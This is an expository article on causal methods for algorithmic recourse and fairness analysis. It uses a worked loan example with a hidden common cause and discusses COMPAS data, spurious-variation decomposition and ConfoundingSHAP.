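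Knowing that only some pairs of features share hidden causes should narrow the bounds, but computing them is then no longer a linear problem. The formula for this case also seems to be wrong. Suppose one hidden cause affects $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a separate one affects $X_2$ and $X_3$. The formula treats the response types of $X_1$ and $X_3$ as independent once we know the type of $X_2$. But the type of $X_2$ depends on both hidden causes, so knowing it can make the other two types dependent. The narrower bounds could therefore exclude the true value, though the bounds for unrestricted confounding aren't affected. The method of Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim avoids this problem by giving each hidden cause its own variable.

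The paper reports no experimental figures. In one paragraph of preliminary evidence, it reports that for some combinations of classifier, data and individual, the method found actions with a lower bound above the threshold of 0.5, and that the bounds were typically narrower when only some pairs were confounded. We therefore don't know how often the method would give real applicants useful advice. Von Kügelgen and colleagues presented the paper at a workshop in 2021 and left a fuller study for later.

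The method is also limited to small problems because the number of response types grows quickly. With three features of three values each, where the first affects the second and both affect the third, there are about 1.6 million combinations of response types.

### What should applicant B do?

The loan example is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose B gets a raise. The new score will be 0.9 if B then has high savings and 0.3 if not. If $s$ is the chance of high savings, the expected score is

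$$0.3 + 0.6\,s,$$

which reaches 0.7 when $s$ is at least two-thirds. B has low savings on a low income, so B's response type is either "never" or "follow". Only a "follow" would have high savings after the raise, so $s$ is the share of "follows" among people with B's record.

**Without hidden causes**, the share of low earners who would have high savings on a high income is the same as the share of today's high earners who have them. As calculated earlier for the earnings model, at least 60 of every 80 low earners with low savings would have high savings on a high income, so $s$ is between 0.75 and 1. The expected score is therefore between $0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.75 = 0.75$ and $0.3 + 0.6 = 0.90$. Even the lower bound exceeds the approval threshold of 0.7, so the expected score is guaranteed to be high enough for approval.

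**If income and savings share a hidden cause**, we can't use high earners to infer the types of low earners. The records show only that 40% of all applicants have B's record, not how many of them are "never" and how many are "follow". So $s$ can be anything from 0 to 1 and the expected score anything from 0.30 to 0.90, which means the lender can no longer guarantee a result.

**Raising savings directly** gives B a score of $0.1 + 0.6 = 0.70$ in either case. Income doesn't depend on savings, so it stays low, and the lender can calculate the score from its own formula alone. If B also raised income, the score would be 0.90.

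| What B changes | No hidden cause | Hidden cause allowed | Earlier figures for family wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| income | 0.75 to 0.90 | 0.30 to 0.90 | 0.525 to 0.60 |
| savings | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| both | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The last column shows how badly the advice could go wrong. If those figures are correct, 10 of every 100 people with B's record come from wealthy families. If we also assume that a higher income never lowers anyone's savings, a raise would give high savings to three-quarters of those 10 and a third of the other 90, or 37.5 people in all. (Without that assumption, the total could be up to 50.) A lender that ignored family wealth would tell all 100 to expect a score of at least 0.75, but at least half of them would still be refused after the raise.

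A small amount of confounding is enough to remove the guarantee. Let $\delta$ again be the difference in the share with high savings that would remain between today's high and low earners if everyone had a high income. The lower bound on B's expected score is $0.75 - 0.75\,\delta$, which falls below 0.7 when $\delta$ exceeds about 7 percentage points. In the family wealth model, $\delta$ is 30 points. The two assumptions that narrowed the bounds on A's attributions don't help here, because that model satisfies both and a raise still has no effect on B's savings there.

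An experiment would be more useful. Suppose the lender randomised income and learned that 65% of people would have high savings on a high income. B's expected score after a raise would then be between 0.525 and 0.675, so a raise alone wouldn't be enough in expectation.

A guarantee in expectation also doesn't guarantee any individual's score. Nobody in this example scores 0.75, and even without hidden causes, up to a quarter of the people who followed the advice to raise their income could end up with 0.3. Von Kügelgen and colleagues mention a stricter rule that considers the worst outcome instead of the average. By that rule, only the advice about savings is safe for B, but it may also be the hardest to follow, since B would have to save more on the same low income. The researchers suggest that a lender could instead show applicants the bounds and costs for each action and let them choose.

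### Data from before and after

A lender that gives advice can follow up on the people who take it. Plečko and colleagues use the term *recourse data* for records of the same individuals before and after an action. They point out that a second application isn't quite the counterfactual that earlier work tried to predict, because some of a person's circumstances will have changed in the meantime.

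Their example is a student who failed an exam without going to office hours. The score depends on attendance, ability, stress and sleep. With everything else unchanged, attending would have raised this student's score from 0 to the pass mark of 1. But stress and sleep will be different at the resit. Under the example's equations, a student with this record who attends has only a 50% chance of passing.

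Predicting the second result therefore requires knowing how closely it is related to the first. Plečko and colleagues compare a person's rank among people with the same values of the feature's direct causes, before and after the action. A parameter $\tau$ measures how well the two ranks agree. They are identical when $\tau$ is 1 and unrelated when it is 0. An analyst can't determine $\tau$ from ordinary records, which contain each person only once, and so has to try several values. Recourse data can determine it if the ranks follow the assumed type of relationship.

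The data can also show that the assumptions are wrong. Plečko and colleagues ran simulations based on 10,459 home-equity credit applicants, using 5,000 ordinary records and 500 follow-ups. Their test worked correctly when the assumptions were true, and usually detected the violation when everyone's rank improved after the action. When the assumptions fail, they propose learning directly from the follow-ups how a person's later features depend on the earlier ones. With enough data, this was more accurate than ignoring the earlier features.

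All of this assumes no hidden common causes. The test may also fail if there are some, a possibility the paper mentions only in a footnote. Even so, follow-ups could help with B's problem. The lender could track people with B's record who later got a raise and see how many went on to have high savings. Family wealth may have shaped both features originally, but that isn't a problem if it doesn't influence who gets the raise.

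If it does have an influence, the follow-ups are confounded too. Suppose people from wealthy families are four times as likely to get a raise. They would make up 31% of the follow-ups instead of 10%. Of those who got a raise, 46% would have high savings, compared with 37.5% if raises were random. Plečko and colleagues can correct for differences in who acts on the advice only if those differences depend on recorded features. The lender could avoid the problem by holding the wage-subsidy lottery among refused applicants.

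Follow-ups are also useful because advice can fail for reasons unrelated to confounding. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, show that population trends can make advice out of date before the person reapplies. Advice can also become invalid when people act on it and the lender then retrains its model on the results, a problem studied in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025).

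### Has recent work dealt with hidden causes?

In *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026) look for a single action that works under every graph that fits the data, but none of their graphs has a hidden common cause. Their results still support the advice to B. In a simulated loan study with eight candidate graphs, their method found an action for 92% of refused applicants when they could raise their savings directly, and for 2% when they could not.

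Requiring success under only half of the graphs increased the 2% to about 20%. But relaxing the requirement can produce bad advice. In a test with 20 features, Li and colleagues required success under 80% of the graphs. The method gave advice to 436 of 1,000 people. Every recommendation passed a second check against the fitted models, but only 184 worked in the simulation that had generated the data. Li and colleagues warn that a hidden common cause could mean the true graph isn't among the candidates.

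*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) takes the whole causal model as given and leaves uncertainty about the graph to future work. *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems* (2019) includes hidden confounders but assumes that a latent-variable model can estimate them reasonably well. The lender's records don't justify that assumption, because the earnings model and the wealth model fit the records equally well but differ on whether a raise would help B.

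An instrument may help. *Flow IV* (2025) uses one to identify counterfactuals for individuals even when hidden causes affect both the treatment and the outcome. It trains invertible neural networks that allow the treatment's noise to be correlated with the outcome's. The paper isn't about recourse. Its networks are invertible, so a person's record must determine their noise exactly. B's record doesn't, because many people with different noise values have low income and low savings. The lender would need finer records, such as exact amounts, as well as an instrument like the lottery.

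## How much of the link between a feature and a prediction is not causal?

Many disputes over prediction models are about differences between groups. COMPAS, for example, scores American criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) analyses a data set in which African-American defendants are about 25 percentage points more likely than other defendants to score above 5 out of 10. Race is a *protected attribute*, a characteristic that society thinks should not affect such decisions. It may raise the score by influencing, for example, how often the police arrest someone. But race and the score may also have common causes, in which case some or all of the gap isn't an effect of race.

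### Seeing minus doing

The *spurious part* of the link between $X = x$ and an outcome is the difference between observing $x$ and setting it:

$$P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid do(x)).$$

*A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) shows that the gap between two groups equals the effect of moving from $x_0$ to $x_1$, plus the spurious part for $x_1$, minus the spurious part for $x_0$.

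In the loan example with the earlier figures for family wealth, the spurious part of the average score is $0.78 - 0.69 = 0.09$ for high incomes and $0.22 - 0.31 = -0.09$ for low ones. The gap of 0.56 between the two groups is therefore made up of a causal effect of 0.38 and a spurious part of 0.18.

The lender can't work this out from its records of income and savings. The spurious part of the gap would be zero in the earnings model and 0.36 in the wealth model, and the no-assumption bounds allow anything from −0.12 to 0.48. (If it is negative, confounding hides some of income's effect.)

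### Updating only some of the noise terms

When there are several common causes, we may want to know how much each one contributes. Suppose the lender records family wealth and whether the applicant's parents have degrees. The parents have degrees in half of the families. Wealth is high in 80% of those families and 20% of the others, and parents' education affects income and savings only through wealth. All the earlier figures stay the same.

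When we observe a high income, we update the distribution of the causal model's noise terms on this evidence, a step called *abduction*. We skip this step if we set income ourselves, because a value we chose is not evidence about the noise terms.

Plečko and Bareinboim's method covers the cases in between. In a *partially abducted submodel*, the equations stay the same, but we divide the noise terms into a group $U_1$ that keeps its original distribution and a group $U_2$ that we update on the evidence. The noise terms then have the distribution $P(u_1)\,P(u_2 \mid u_1, x)$, and the probability of the outcome is

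$$P(y \mid x^{U_1}) = \sum_{u_1} P(u_1)\,P(y \mid x, u_1).$$

If $U_1$ is empty, this is the ordinary conditional probability $P(y \mid x)$. If $U_1$ contains all the noise terms that create a spurious link between $X$ and $Y$, it equals $P(y \mid do(x))$. To get from the first probability to the second, we can move these noise terms into $U_1$ one at a time and record how much the result changes at each step.

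In the loan example, among high-income applicants, 94% of those whose parents have degrees come from wealthy families, compared with 50% of those whose parents don't. If we don't use income to update the probability that an applicant's parents have degrees, we give these two groups equal weight, so the share from wealthy families is 72% instead of 80%.

| Noise terms we update | Wealthy share, high income | Score, high income | Score, low income | Gap |
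|---|---|---|---|---|
| education and wealth | 0.80 | 0.780 | 0.220 | 0.560 |
| wealth only | 0.72 | 0.756 | 0.244 | 0.512 |
| neither | 0.50 | 0.690 | 0.310 | 0.380 |

Parents' education therefore accounts for 0.048 of the spurious 0.18, and the variation in wealth that parents' education doesn't explain accounts for the other 0.132.

In a Markovian model with measured common causes $Z_1, \dots, Z_k$, we can compute every step from data if we take causes before their effects. After we have moved the noise terms of the first $i$ common causes into $U_1$, the probability is

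$$\sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z_{i+1}, \dots, z_k \mid z_1, \dots, z_i, x)\,P(z_1, \dots, z_i).$$

(The paper's own worked example contains an arithmetical slip. It divides a spurious part of 0.24 into 0.06 and 0.18, but the formula gives 0.14 and 0.10.)

The order matters because, if we started with wealth, we would need to know how each family's wealth would have differed if the parents' education had been different. We can learn only how often wealth is high at each level of education from the records. Plečko and Bareinboim prove more generally that, in the wrong order, the graph and the observed distribution may not determine the result. They use two models that share both. When they move the noise term of the later common cause first, the expected outcome is 1 in one model and 0.93 in the other.

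### When the common causes are hidden

In a semi-Markovian model, a hidden cause can affect several measured variables, so common causes no longer each have their own noise term. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore list every hidden cause that has a directed path to $X$ and a directed path to $Y$ that avoids $X$. They move these hidden causes into $U_1$ in groups and record the changes as before. The changes still add up to the whole spurious effect.

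Their theorem states that we can compute $P(y \mid x^{U_1})$ from data if two conditions hold:

- No hidden cause in $U_1$ directly affects the outcome.
- Take the measured variables, other than $X$, that $U_1$ directly affects. Every hidden cause on the list that influences any of them must also be in $U_1$.

Because of the second condition, we have to treat some causes as a group. Suppose parents' education and the region where the applicant grew up both affect income and savings, and a hidden cause affects both education and region. We can then compute how much education and region contribute together, but this method can't divide the total between them.

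The theorem is too broad as stated, because the original loan graph meets both conditions. Family wealth is the only hidden cause on the list, and the only measured variables it directly affects are income and savings. The theorem therefore implies that the lender can compute the effect of income on the score, which we know is impossible. The theorem must also require that $X$ does not affect the variables in the second condition.

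Adding this requirement still doesn't make every split computable. In one of the paper's examples, $X$ shares one hidden cause with $Z_1$ and another with $Z_2$, and the outcome is $X + Z_1 + Z_2$. The spurious part for $X = 1$ is 1/6. By the paper's definition, the first hidden cause contributes 1/24 and the second 1/8, but its formulas give 1/12 for each. The formulas don't account for the two hidden causes becoming dependent once we know that $X = 1$. At least one of them must be present for $X$ to be 1, so if one is absent, the other must be present.

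A different formula wouldn't help, because the split depends on how we classify any random variation that affects only $X$. We could count it as part of the first hidden cause or as part of $X$'s own noise, and the data would look the same either way.

Even so, we can sometimes compute one part of the spurious association when the total is unknown. If the lender records parents' education but not wealth, it can calculate that parents' education accounts for 0.048 of the gap, but it can't tell how much of the other 0.512 is spurious.

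### Age and sex in the COMPAS data

Plečko and Bareinboim apply the Markovian version to COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida. They compare white defendants with everyone else and treat sex and age as the common causes. The spurious part for white defendants is −0.026 ± 0.004, which means that their rate on the outcome is 2.6 percentage points lower than the rate for all defendants would be if everyone's race were set to white. Sex accounts for −0.004 and age for −0.022, or about 85% of the total. We would expect this result if white defendants were older on average and older people were rated as less risky.

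The paper doesn't report the spurious part for the other defendants, so we can't tell how much of the gap between the two groups is spurious. The formula also treats sex and age as causes of race, which can't be literally true. If separate hidden causes linked race to sex and race to age, the total could still be correct, but the split would have the problem just described.

The way people enter the data may also link race and age. The records cover only people who came before the courts, and both race and age may affect who does. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) presents a sensitivity analysis for this kind of selection, in which the parameter is the share of the population missing from the data.

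### Dividing the bias among measured variables

*ConfoundingSHAP* is designed for studies of treatments. Its purpose is to find out which background variables make a comparison of treated and untreated people misleading. For a set $T$ of measured variables, let $\delta_T$ be the average difference in outcome between treated and untreated people who have the same values of $T$. Let $\tau$ be the average effect after adjusting for all the measured variables. The value function is the remaining bias with its sign reversed:

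$$v(T) = -(\delta_T - \tau).$$

The Shapley values therefore add up to the bias of the raw comparison.

We can apply ConfoundingSHAP to the loan example with high income as the treatment. The raw difference in scores is 0.56. It falls to 0.512 after adjusting for parents' education, and to 0.38 after adjusting for wealth or for both. The bias to divide is again 0.18, but ConfoundingSHAP assigns 0.024 to education and 0.156 to wealth, while Plečko and Bareinboim's method assigns them 0.048 and 0.132. The splits differ because ConfoundingSHAP averages over both orders of adjustment, and adjusting for education removes no further bias when wealth comes first. Plečko and Bareinboim use only the order in which education comes first. Neither split is more correct, because Plečko and Bareinboim's method measures where the spurious link originates and ConfoundingSHAP measures how useful each variable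 is for adjustment.

The main result is that the method finds confounders in tests where researchers already know which variables are confounders. In simulations with 17 variables, the five confounders consistently had the five largest values, while variables that affected only the treatment or only the outcome had values close to zero. The variables were drawn independently, so the simulations didn't include overlapping confounders like education and wealth.

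The researchers also used data on 1,054 patients from a randomised trial of HIV drugs. All the values were close to zero for the real trial, as they should be when treatment is random. When the researchers replaced the treatments and outcomes with confounded ones, the confounders had the largest values. But a value of zero doesn't prove a variable is harmless, because its positive and negative contributions may cancel out.

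ConfoundingSHAP can't detect unmeasured confounding because it treats the estimate that adjusts for every measured variable as the true effect, which makes the remaining bias zero by definition. If the lender recorded parents' education but not wealth, the method would find a total bias of 0.048, assign all of it to education and treat the other 0.512 as the effect of income. The paper acknowledges that the results depend on which variables were measured and warns against using them to certify that an adjustment is sufficient.

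### How much depends on the graph?

Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, demonstrate their software by analysing the income gap between men and women in census data twice. In the first analysis, they treat education as a common cause of gender and income, and working hours as a mediator. Women are about 19 percentage points more likely than men to have a low income, and about 16 of those points are a direct effect of gender. In the second analysis, they treat native country and "relationship", a person's role in the household, as the common causes, and working hours and occupation as mediators. With these assumptions, 97% of the gap is spurious and gender has almost no effect.

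The data are the same, so the difference must come from which variables are chosen and where they are placed in the graph. A person's role in the household doesn't cause their gender. If we assume that gender influences the role, the same association counts as an effect of gender.

The results for COMPAS also depend on the graph. Plečko and Bareinboim allow race to affect the outcome through prior offences and the seriousness of the charge. Rho and colleagues combine the FCI algorithm with background knowledge and arrive at a graph in which race has no causal path to the score. Under that graph, the whole gap of 25 points is spurious. Their 95% interval, 23.5 to 27.7 points, is narrow even though the method allows hidden causes, because if race has no effect on the score, the spurious part equals the raw gap, which can be estimated directly from the data. The interval doesn't include the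 possibility that the graph is wrong.

*Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) works out which hidden causes prevent us from separating the spurious part from the effect. It starts with a graph that contains the protected attribute, the outcome, measured common causes of the two, and *mediators*, which lie on the causal paths from the attribute to the outcome. Hidden causes may already link the attribute to the measured common causes. The table shows what happens if we add one more double-headed arrow.

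| The extra hidden cause affects | Can we compute the spurious part? |
|---|---|
| mediators and outcome | yes |
| common causes and outcome | only if a more detailed graph helps |
| attribute and mediators | only if a more detailed graph helps |
| common causes and mediators | only if a more detailed graph helps |
| attribute and outcome | no |

The loan graph belongs in the third row, with income as the attribute and savings as the mediator. The graph that includes the employer savings scheme is an example where more detail helps.

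### Is a spurious gap a fair one?

Rho and colleagues describe their result as how much the chance of a high score would have increased if a defendant of another race had been African-American. In their own graph, that increase is zero. As *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) explains, an intervention on an attribute can't affect the outcome through a common cause, so a spurious part can describe a difference between groups but not what would happen if the attribute changed.

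A spurious gap between groups can still be unfair. Lenders have rejected applicants because of their zip codes, a practice known as *redlining* that disproportionately affects some minority groups. If past segregation shaped both who lives in an area and how lenders treat it, a causal graph might classify the resulting gap as spurious. Rho and colleagues argue that such a gap can be unfair when the outcome is an algorithm's score, because the algorithm may use the zip code or infer it from other data, and so discriminate against the people who live there.

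Their argument seems right, but it relies on a moral judgement about which inputs a program should use, and neither method can supply that. It also relies on a factual claim about how the program works. An auditor could check this claim by editing the inputs, whichever graph is correct.
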